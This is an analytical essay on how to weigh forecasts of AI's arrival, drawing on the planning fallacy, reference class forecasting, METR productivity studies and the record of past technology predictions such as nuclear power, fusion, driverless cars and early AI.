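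Personal bets are easier to interpret, since they have a date and a clear outcome, but the sums are usually small. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will probably kill everyone, made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that it would do so by the start of 2030. Someone might make such a bet for publicity or fun, so it is weak evidence that he thought the probability was 50%. A forecaster's decision to put off saving for retirement because of AI would be stronger evidence, although this too could be a hedge.

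### Warnings that cost the speaker something

A forecast that hurts the strategy its author favours is a statement against interest, so it is less likely to be strategic. Amodei's call to slow down looks a little like this. An executive who cared only about the share price might have waited, because the call came only weeks before Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The sale could raise as much as $100 billion and add billions to Amodei's wealth (Ortutay and Condon, 2026, *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public*).

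However, it is not clear how much the call hurt his interests. Investors may take a warning about powerful AI as a sign that the company has a valuable product. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Asking the whole industry to slow down requires less sacrifice than doing it alone, though a sincere person might also think that slowing down alone would achieve nothing.

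A lawsuit would be a clearer downside of giving a warning. Someone asking a court to stop an AI company from building more advanced models could quote its leaders' own warnings. But a downside is evidence of sincerity only if the speaker foresaw it.

Company leaders who think about lawsuits have a reason to say less in public about danger and early dates. If in 2027 an executive who used to predict AGI within three years stops giving dates, they may have changed their mind or taken legal advice.

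### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's timelines

A strategic statement can also make a timeline look longer than it is. In 2025, people argued about whether this had happened at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (20 December 2025), Yudkowsky asked insiders to correct his view of Open Philanthropy's history. He believed that before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the organisation and its allies in Oxford had relied on a median AGI date about 30 years away and a probability of AI catastrophe below 10%. He accused them of letting these views control funding and of promoting them at the expense of better ones. His main example on timelines was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then an Open Philanthropy employee. Its median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, was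 2050. Yudkowsky recalled staff telling him that the report represented the kind of view that would decide whether his own institute got money.

Yudkowsky mostly alleges sincere error, but a commenter on his post suggested that there was also a strategic element. The commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved with, but not that it was dangerous.

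If the commenter remembers this correctly, people close to Open Philanthropy were concealing an interest in short timelines. Unlike a company, they would have wanted to avoid attracting people to AI. This wouldn't show that they privately expected AGI soon, because someone can take short timelines seriously while thinking them unlikely. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, wrote publicly that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and the speakers may have believed nothing more extreme than that.

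Another commenter, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that a median of about 30 years fairly summarised Open Philanthropy's beliefs around 2020. But the commenter thought Open Philanthropy had published its reports to improve the discussion, and hadn't tried to promote those beliefs. The commenter also said the median made little difference to grants for technical research, because nearly everyone preferred to act on shorter timelines, where their work could have more influence. This is the planning weight discussed earlier, so the grants don't show that Open Philanthropy secretly expected AGI sooner than it said.

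The same commenter gave an example of secrecy with an honest purpose. Someone at Open Philanthropy refused to tell them their opinion, so that grantees wouldn't adjust their own views to match. The commenter found this frustrating, but it was a sensible precaution, because a researcher who knows a funder's median date has an incentive to agree with it.

They also disagreed about how to interpret a later report by Tom Davidson, which implied shorter timelines than Cotra's and came out two months after ChatGPT. A cynic might suspect that Open Philanthropy had held the report back until short timelines became respectable. The commenter replied that a big, dysfunctional organisation couldn't have noticed the change in opinion, reversed its policy and finished a report in two months.

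An engineer who had worked on the model added that a version existed by December 2021, and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT. If the engineer is right, the conclusions weren't a reaction to ChatGPT. But this also weakens the commenter's argument, because an organisation with a finished report can release it quickly. The delay may be innocent, since Open Philanthropy usually had outside experts review its reports, which took a long time.

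A researcher described a 2017 exercise in which eight people, many of them well-known staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew their probabilities for AGI without seeing each other's answers. Their median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. This is good evidence that many people there privately expected AGI much sooner than Yudkowsky thought. It doesn't show that anyone misled the public, because Cotra's 2050 was a different person's forecast of a different event. It also doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question about which views determined where the money went.

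Much of the dispute depends on memory:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 report had a median date of 2050 | Documented |
| Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance within 20 years | Documented in 2016 |
| Davidson's report came out two months after ChatGPT | Documented |
| Eight people in Oxford had a middle date of 2034 | The organiser's account, using answers from 2017 |
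| Davidson's model existed by December 2021 | An engineer's recollection, which old files could confirm |
| Staff told Yudkowsky that Cotra's report represented the view behind funding | Yudkowsky's recollection |
| Advisers wanted to keep their interest in short timelines secret | One listener's recollection of a 2018 talk, without the speakers' names |
| Grants favoured scenarios with shorter timelines | Commenters' impressions, which grant records could test |

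The documents show that Open Philanthropy published a late median date and also took an early arrival seriously. The claim that people close to it said one thing in private and another in public rests on a single memory of a talk seven years earlier. Testing that claim would require notes from the talk, or emails from that period, in which the speakers gave actual probabilities.

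## Builders' schedules and the planning fallacy

An AI executive may predict too early a date even without a stake in the forecast. People often underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they gain nothing by it and know that similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, and it could affect someone building AI whether they wanted to race, pause or just finish the product.

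The idea comes from *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the US military by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who published it more widely in 1979. They distinguish between two kinds of information. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as a new novel's plot and author. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels usually sell. People planning a project tend to rely on singular information. They list the steps, estimate how long each will take and add up the estimates.

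Schedules go wrong because a project can be late in many ways, each of them unlikely. A builder finishes on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If ten independent problems each have a 10% chance of causing a delay, the chance of avoiding all ten is about 35%. Safety margins are usually too small because people stay too close to their first estimate. Knowing a project in detail can make the estimate worse, because the project then seems unlike any other. Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how long similar projects usually take, instead of trying to imagine what might go wrong with this one.

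### Students' predictions about their theses

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 Canadian psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would submit them. The students gave a best estimate and said when they would finish if everything went as well or as badly as it possibly could.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Share who finished in time |
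|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 55.5 days | 10.8% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 55.5 days | 48.7% |

Even the worst-case forecasts were too early for about half the students. The averages also leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. But students who predicted they would take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77). An AI company's dates could similarly be too early but still correctly show which of its projects will finish first.

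Students might have given early dates to look good. To test this, Buehler and colleagues told some students in a second study that the researchers would check their predictions against the results. These students were just as optimistic as the others, so the bias seems sincere. On average, students in this study were 74% sure of finishing their academic work by the date they gave, but only 37% did.

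Past experience didn't help much, because the students hardly used it. When another group thought aloud while making predictions, 71% of their thoughts were about their plans and only 1% were about past problems. They also tended to blame past lateness on temporary circumstances, which made it seem irrelevant.

In a fourth study, reminding students how close to the deadline they usually finished made no significant difference. Another group got the reminder and also described how this assignment could take as long as usual. Their average prediction was 7.0 days, compared with 5.5 for students who got no reminder, and 60% finished within their predicted time, compared with 29%. The exercise removed the bias by making some students too pessimistic, but individual predictions were no more accurate and were still wrong by about two days on average.

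### Doers and observers

Buehler and colleagues then asked other students to predict when the students in the fourth study who had received no reminder would finish. These observers saw each student's own prediction, along with that student's plans, past record or both. The work took 6.8 days on average, while the students doing it had predicted 5.5 and the observers 8.5.

The observers were less optimistic, but no more accurate. Their predictions were off by 2.7 days on average, compared with 1.8 for the doers, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly half the observers mentioned the doer's past record, while almost none of the doers did. But the record was misleading, because the doers finished this assignment much earlier than they said they usually finished such work.

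An outsider who thinks an AI company's schedule is too optimistic may therefore be right about the direction of the error and still overcorrect. The midpoint of the two groups' averages was 7.0 days, very close to the actual figure. This result comes from only one short assignment, but it suggests that a reader shouldn't simply replace the builders' date with their critics'.

### Honest optimism or deliberate understatement

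Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, thinks the planning fallacy explains only part of why they run late and over budget. He argues that planners often deliberately understate time and cost to win approval, which he calls strategic misrepresentation. In 2002, he and two colleagues published a study of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten had cost more than planned, the average overrun across all the projects was 28%, and estimates had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg argued that honest mistakes should go in both directions, or at least shrink as planners learn from them.

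Buehler and colleagues accept that promoters of public works may deliberately give optimistic figures to win political support, but the students they studied had no project to get approved and were still optimistic. Kahneman and Tversky say that the planning fallacy is common even where people are penalised for underestimating. The students kept making the same mistake because they explained away their past lateness, so 70 years without improvement in planners' estimates doesn't by itself show dishonesty.

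Projects can also run late on average even when every estimate is honest and unbiased. Suppose five firms bid for a job that will take 100 weeks. Their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 20 weeks, and the client chooses the firm with the shortest estimate. That estimate will be about 77 weeks on average, so the typical job will run about 23 weeks late. This selection effect could easily occur with AI too if investors and journalists pay most attention to the company with the earliest date.

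Large overruns therefore don't show how many planners were lying. The tests in the previous section, such as comparing planners' private estimates with their public ones, would give better evidence. Both explanations are probably partly right for large projects, but the evidence here doesn't show how much each contributes.

The right remedy depends on whether the planner is honest. An honest planner may welcome data on past projects, but a dishonest one can get around a predictable correction. For example, a planner whose real estimate is 28 months, and who knows the reviewer will add 39%, can submit a schedule of 20 months. The corrected figure is then 27.8 months, almost the same as the planner's real estimate, so the correction has had almost no effect. Someone independent should therefore check the original estimate as well.

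### Reference class forecasting

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their outcomes to be used as a base rate. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way of combining such a base rate with an expert's own judgement:

1. Choose a reference class. A broad class provides more data, but its members may have little in common with the case at hand.
2. Find out how those cases turned out, including how much they varied.
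3. Make an estimate from what you know about this particular case.
4. Judge how well estimates of this kind have predicted outcomes in the past.
5. Move the estimate towards the average of the reference class. The worse such estimates usually are, the further it should move.

As a formula, this is:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (own estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when similar books average 4,000. If the editor can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, *r* is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 8,800 copies. Kahneman and Tversky suggested the procedure but hadn't tested it systematically.

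*Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a simpler version, used by Flyvbjerg, which compares the predicted and actual costs of many past projects and adds the typical overrun to a new estimate. This makes it easier to find a reference class, because the planners of a bridge and a computer system may make similar mistakes even though the projects have little in common.

The British government builds this kind of correction into its planning. Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, wrote guidance for its transport department, following earlier advice from the finance ministry. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives the following increases, or "uplifts", for the planned duration of a project's works:

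| Type of project | Lower uplift | Upper uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1% | 4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 2% | 39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 1% | 20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3% | 25% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 10% | 54% |

The upper figure is the average overrun for past projects, not a worst case. It is measured against the schedule at an early planning stage. The lower figure is a target for when the contract is signed, if the planners have dealt with the main risks.

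The Treasury's example is a specialist hospital with a planned duration of 28 months. This is a non-standard building, so officials start with the upper uplift of 39%:

28 × 1.39 = 38.9 months

Officials can reduce the uplift if they have dealt with some of the usual causes of delay. In the example, they hire a proven contractor, reuse a successful design, research demand, investigate the site and partly fix the business case. These steps remove 23.8% of the uplift, leaving an uplift of 29.7% and a forecast of 36.3 months. If officials have dealt with all the usual causes by the time they sign the contract, the uplift falls to 2% and the forecast to 28.6 months. The Treasury wants clear evidence, preferably independently checked, before officials reduce an uplift.

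An "inadequate" business case is the largest cause of delay for such buildings, accounting for 22% of the overrun. The inadequacy could be an honest oversight or a deliberate omission, so this breakdown can't settle Flyvbjerg's dispute with the psychologists.

The figures come from a 2002 study, but the government still uses this approach. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) tells officials to increase their cost and time estimates, and to use the generic uplifts only if their organisation has no evidence of its own.

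A single uplift also doesn't show how much projects vary. Suppose ten similar projects ran over by 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 140%. The average overrun is 40%, which would extend a 24-month plan to 33.6 months. The median is 25%, which would extend it to 30 months. A planner who wants an 80% chance of finishing on time should add 60%, for a total of 38.4 months. Anyone correcting an AI company's median date should use the median overrun, because a few very large overruns can raise the average.

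### METR's trial of AI coding tools

Software developers can also misjudge how fast they worked, even after finishing. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

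The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Among outside experts, economists predicted a reduction of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Unlike Buehler's observers, these outsiders were more optimistic than the people doing the work.

One possible reason is that the outsiders had a misleading reference class. Two earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster, but on more artificial tasks. The developers in METR's trial were working on large, demanding projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. An expert who relied on the earlier experiments would have followed Kahneman and Tversky's advice and still got the wrong answer.

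The trial is out of date because the developers used AI from the first half of 2025. In a follow-up that began that August, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both estimates could be due to chance, and METR thinks they probably understate the time saved. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason. The experiment therefore left out many of the people and tasks that AI helped most.

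Self-reported speedups are higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. But the median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR expected this gap, since people use AI for extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's own staff, who presumably knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more realistic or relied too much on an old result.

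Newer measurements depend less on people's estimates of their own speed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make an AI training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

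The estimate mentioned earlier, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give speeds from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

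AI is now speeding up AI research, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and people's impressions of their own speed are a poor guide to it. Companies also don't always speed up when their programmers do. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI tools made coding more productive, but output rose by less. With AI agents, this was partly because people took longer to review the code and sent it back for changes more often.

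This matters for any roadmap that counts on AI to do much of the work. Suppose a company has three years of research left at its old pace and plans to finish in one year because its engineers feel three times as fast. If research as a whole is only 1.5 times as fast, the remaining research will take two years.

### From a company's roadmap to the arrival of AGI

A company's roadmap is a plan by the people doing the work, so the planning fallacy should apply to it. If a company says it will have an automated researcher by a certain month, the obvious reference class is its own earlier schedules for projects of similar difficulty. Until someone has checked those schedules against what happened, it is reasonable to expect the company to be somewhat late. A late company may still appear to be on time if it has loosened its definition of an automated researcher.

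AGI, however, could come from any of several companies, and it arrives when the first of them succeeds. Suppose seven companies each plan to build it in four years, but each will actually take between 3 and 11 years, with all durations in that range equally likely. Each company will take seven years on average and has a seven in eight chance of being late. But if their delays are independent, the first company to finish will take four years on average, which matches the planned schedule.

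AI companies' delays won't be fully independent, because the companies use similar methods and chips. If they all got stuck on the same problem for the same length of time, the average wait for AGI would be seven years, as if there were only one company. The actual average is probably somewhere between seven years and what it would be if the delays were independent. So even if we knew exactly how late AI companies usually are, we couldn't just add that delay to the forecast date for AGI.

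Unlike a hospital or a thesis, AI can speed up the work of building it. If six years of work remain at today's pace and the pace doubles after two years, the work will take four years, so a forecast that assumes a constant pace will be two years too late. But many recent forecasts already include such a speed-up, and counting it again would make them too early.

Sarma and colleagues found that forecasts of AGI have mostly moved earlier, whereas building schedules tend to slip later. This doesn't prove that the old forecasts were too late, since AGI hasn't arrived, but it is a reason not to assume that today's are too early. The planning fallacy also concerns people's own projects, and many of these forecasters were observers.

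There may be no good reference class for AGI. Kahneman and Tversky thought some forecasts were essentially unique, such as the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. The closest substitute is other technologies that people promised by a certain date, but these differ from AGI in ways that could make it arrive earlier or later than a forecast based on them.

The planning fallacy may be more of a problem for AI safety. A company that promises to finish new safeguards before AGI arrives is forecasting its own project, which will probably take longer than planned. But AGI could come from any company, so it could arrive on schedule even if the safeguards are late.

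## What became of technology forecasts made by their proponents

Other technologies are the nearest thing AGI has to a reference class. If promoters of nuclear power and driverless cars usually gave dates that were too early, we would have reason to expect the same from AI's promoters. Researchers have checked well over a thousand old technology forecasts, but none of the large reviews recorded whether the forecaster had a stake in the technology, so they show how often forecasts fail but not whether proponents do worse than other people.

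### Reviews of old forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely before 2000. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) used eight judges' ratings of how those forecasts turned out. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared the predicted year of each event with the year it happened. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) used the same method on forecasts at least ten years ahead, including some about population and the economy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined forecasts from the 1990s about warfare in 2020.

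| Review | Forecasts checked | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Judges' average rating was "good" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | Event came close to the predicted year | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | Event came close to the predicted year | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Technology existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

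In the second and third reviews, a forecast was "close" if the event came within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, counted either side of that date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

Much of the difference between 14% and 76% comes from the scoring. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that an armed drone would exist by 2020, and one appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a complete success, because the drone existed by the deadline. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because it came 15 years early and their rule allows an error of only 7.5 years. Kott and Perconti also required only that a working system exist somewhere in the world, even if no army used it.

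Kott and Perconti's list includes forecasts that contradict each other. One source predicted that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, while another predicted that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms. Including both made it likely that at least one would score well. But Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "X may be available if research succeeds" into "X will be available", which made some careful forecasters look more wrong than they were.

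Fewer than half of the forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's first list came true on time, though they had been confident in them. Muehlhauser (2017), who was studying long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, points out that they said they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. They also published a second list of "less likely" innovations, with odds that imply probabilities of up to 83%, so they presumably thought each item on the first list was more likely than that.

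Forecasts about computing were more accurate than those about other technologies. Albright's judges rated about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication as correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 87% for technologies that collect or process information and 65% for weapons, vehicles and other physical equipment. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they couldn't explain why from their data. Albright suggests that computers were already improving and getting cheaper at a steady rate in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

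Forecasts based on numerical trends also did better in other fields. In Mullins's review, they succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for forecasts based on expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, which is poor evidence against experts in general. The report was also odd, because some of its predictions were for things that seem to have existed already, such as a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers (the bazooka dates from 1942). Fye and colleagues found that experts were good at predicting which events would happen and worse at predicting when.

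An older review, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), found that fewer than half of Americans' predictions from those years had come true or were on the way to doing so, and that specialists in a field did no better than others. Forecasts of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself. This is a reason to trust a forecast of when AGI will exist a little more than a forecast of when it will affect jobs, and how.

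### Were the forecasts too early or too late?

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate how long a technology would take to arrive as to underestimate it, and Mullins reached the same conclusion. But Mullins's result may understate proponents' optimism, because an error in years could be calculated only for events that had happened, which covered 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. Mullins counted the other 187 as failures, but not as forecasts that were too early.

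Suppose that of ten new technologies, three arrive before the predicted date, three arrive after it and four never arrive. The errors are evenly balanced among the six that arrived, but seven of the ten forecasts were too early. The same thing probably happened in Mullins's data, although some of the 187 forecasts were about matters such as economic growth in a given period, where "too early" means little.

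Only 19 of the 58 events that experts forecast happened. Those 19 came about six years earlier than predicted on average, but this average is misleading because it leaves out the other 39 events and so makes the experts look too cautious.

### Did anyone record the forecaster's stake?

Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of each forecast, and only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. None of the nine covered whether the forecaster had a stake in the outcome. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a 2012 extension for the Pentagon, with 1,055 checked forecasts, which didn't cover this either. The nearest attribute was the type of publication, which is a poor substitute. For example, Mullins's 2018 review put the Club of Rome, which published *The Limits to Growth*,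 in the same category as industry associations.

Her tables allow a rough comparison between NASA, which wrote two of the reports, and everyone else. NASA's budget depends partly on people believing that space technology has a future, yet 34 of its 65 forecasts succeeded (52%), compared with 118 of 370 (32%) for the others. This is a counterexample to the idea that an organisation with a stake will always forecast badly. It doesn't show that having a stake improves a forecast, because NASA could make some of its predictions come true by building the equipment, and many of the other reports dealt with the economy, where only 18% of forecasts succeeded.

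*Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) comes closest to measuring how a stake in a technology affects forecasts about it. Tichy used large German and Austrian surveys from the 1990s that asked experts about future technologies. Those who rated their own knowledge highest were the most optimistic, and among them, people working in business were more optimistic than people in universities or government. Tichy attributes the optimism to the experts' involvement in the work and a tendency to underestimate how hard it is to put an invention into use.

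Financial bias could explain this, but business people may also have known more about products in development. Tichy wrote only four years after the Austrian survey, too soon to check most long-range answers, so his evidence probably shows mainly how the groups differed rather than who turned out to be right.

### Nuclear electricity

Individual cases can at least show what the forecaster stood to gain. In August 1954 the US government allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors, and it wanted utilities to invest in them. A month later Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter".

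People still disagree about what Strauss meant. His son thought he was hinting at fusion, which was then a secret programme. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this and thinks he meant ordinary nuclear power. Neither has made electricity too cheap to meter, but Strauss gave no date beyond "our children", so the remark is hardly a timeline. That same month he made a forecast that few people quote, that industry would have nuclear electricity in five to fifteen years. The Shippingport reactor in Pennsylvania began supplying it in December 1957, sooner than he had predicted.

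The commission's forecasts of capacity are easier to score. In 1962 it expected about 40 gigawatts of American nuclear power by 1980, and the country had about 52. In the early 1970s it expected about 1,000 reactors by 2000, and there were 104. The commission was responsible for promoting nuclear power both times, so its stake had hardly changed, yet its first forecast was too low and its second was almost ten times too high. Between the two forecasts, utilities had ordered many reactors, and the commission assumed the boom would continue. Then demand for electricity slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, construction costs rose, and utilities cancelled many of their orders.

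### Fusion

In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy programme, predicted at a United Nations conference that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In January 1958 British scientists announced that a machine called ZETA had probably produced fusion, and John Cockcroft, who led their laboratory, said he was 90% certain. The scientists withdrew the claim within months. In December 2022 an American laboratory became the first to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, though the lasers used far more electricity than the reaction released. In 2025, fifty years after Bhabha's deadline, nobody was selling electricity from fusion.

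American officials made their forecasts for fusion power depend on funding. A 1976 federal plan gave a date of 1990 for a demonstration power plant if the government spent as much as researchers could use, 2005 if it spent a moderate amount, and no date if funding stayed at its lowest level. In 1980, Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant by 2000, but Congress never provided the money.

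Bhabha's fusion forecast had no condition attached, so it is fair to count it as a broken promise, as critics often do with fusion forecasts in general. The officials' dates depended on spending that never happened. A scientist who says "20 years, if you fund us" has a strong motive to give an early date and a ready excuse if fusion isn't ready by then, but the excuse may also be true. An AI company that says it could build AGI by 2029 with enough computing power is making the same kind of conditional forecast, so it helps to record how much computing power it asked for.

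### Driverless cars

In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. He said this as California's governor signed a law Google wanted, which allowed such cars on public roads. In April 2017 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, began offering rides to selected members of the public in Phoenix, with an employee at the wheel. In October 2020 it opened a driverless service there to the general public. If supervised rides count, Brin's forecast was right. Otherwise it was three years late and fails the 30% rule, which allows a five-year forecast to be only a year and a half late.

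Elon Musk's forecasts for Tesla were much less accurate. In 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which didn't happen. In April 2019 he told investors Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, and within weeks the company raised more than $2 billion. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with employees in the cars.

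The timing of Musk's 2019 forecast fits a strategic statement, although someone who truly expected a million robotaxis would also have wanted to raise money. Brin and Musk both had much to gain from predicting early dates, but Brin missed by a few years at most and Musk by more than five. A reader who knew only that each had a stake would have had to discount both forecasts equally.

### The first AI researchers

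In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems reserved for humans and improve themselves. They thought ten people could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these in two months.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call the forecast for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop very wrong, because every task it listed turned out to be much harder than the organisers thought. About seventy years later, AI systems can do all of these tasks to some degree. But the organisers promised only an advance. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought a program to the workshop that could prove theorems in logic, and a generous judge might count that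 as one.

Armstrong and colleagues also argue that the proposal would have looked reliable in 1955. The organisers had built computers and founded information theory, and their proposal divided the problem into parts and discussed the difficulties. They had often solved hard problems by starting with a simple model and improving it, and they expected this to work again. Nobody yet knew that advanced mathematics would be easier for computers than recognising a face or understanding a sentence. The organisers' optimism looks more like an honest mistake than a sales pitch, although they did need the grant.

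Later forecasts were bolder and had dates. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he said he had been misquoted. The US Defense Department funded much of the research in their laboratories but cut back in the 1970s. The British government also withdrew most of its support for AI research after a critical report in 1973.

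Simon and Minsky were not typical of their field. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports Donald Michie's 1973 poll of 63 experts working in or around AI. Only 17 (27%) expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, while 26 (41%) thought it was more than 50 years away. Some of the early enthusiasm had faded by then, so the same people might have given earlier dates in 1965. But judging the AI researchers of that period by their two most quoted members makes the whole field look more optimistic than it was.

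### Critics of AI

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the early optimists in *Alchemy and AI*, which he wrote in 1965 for the RAND Corporation. He noticed a pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and predicted correctly that it would continue. He explained that the computers of the time could not handle the ambiguity of human language, or the context and unconscious processes that people rely on. Armstrong and colleagues find him "astoundingly prescient", especially for someone with no background in AI.

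Dreyfus went wrong when he turned from predicting the next few years to predicting the limits of the technology. He suggested that computers might be close to the limit of what they could do, and that no work with them could lead directly to intelligent machines. Armstrong and colleagues point out that by 2014 digital computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages well enough to follow, and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Dreyfus hadn't foreseen that researchers would get around the problems he described with new methods.

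In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that would be hard to automate. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for turning left across oncoming traffic. Six years later, Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles with people supervising. Levy and Murnane may have been right about the rules, since Google's engineers relied heavily on machine learning, but their example would still have badly misled lorry drivers about the prospect of automation in their work.

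Critics who gave a date sometimes did better. In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet McCarthy and Michie that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. A computer beat him in 1989, so he would have lost a bet that it would never happen, even though he was right about the state of chess programs in 1968.

### Solar power

Official projections of solar power were too low for years. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises mainly wealthy governments, projected about 244 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. Year after year, the agency projected that new installations would level off, but they kept growing.

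The agency says that its main scenarios show where current and planned policies would lead and are not forecasts. This is a reasonable defence of any single report, but a weaker one of an error repeated for more than a decade. Some critics suspected a bias towards fossil fuels because oil-importing countries had founded the agency in 1974. Ordinary caution could explain the error just as well, since few industries grow by a third every year for long, and an official who predicts such growth risks looking foolish.

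Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, published scenarios in the same period that came closer to what happened than the official forecasts did. Someone who discounted Greenpeace's figures because of its stake and relied on the official ones would have had a worse forecast.

### Why the famous cases mislead

Most of these cases are famous because somebody was wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often proponents fail. Suppose 100 proponents make forecasts and 40 are right. If people remember a third of the failures and a tenth of the successes, they will remember 20 failures and 4 successes, and conclude that proponents are right only about 17% of the time.

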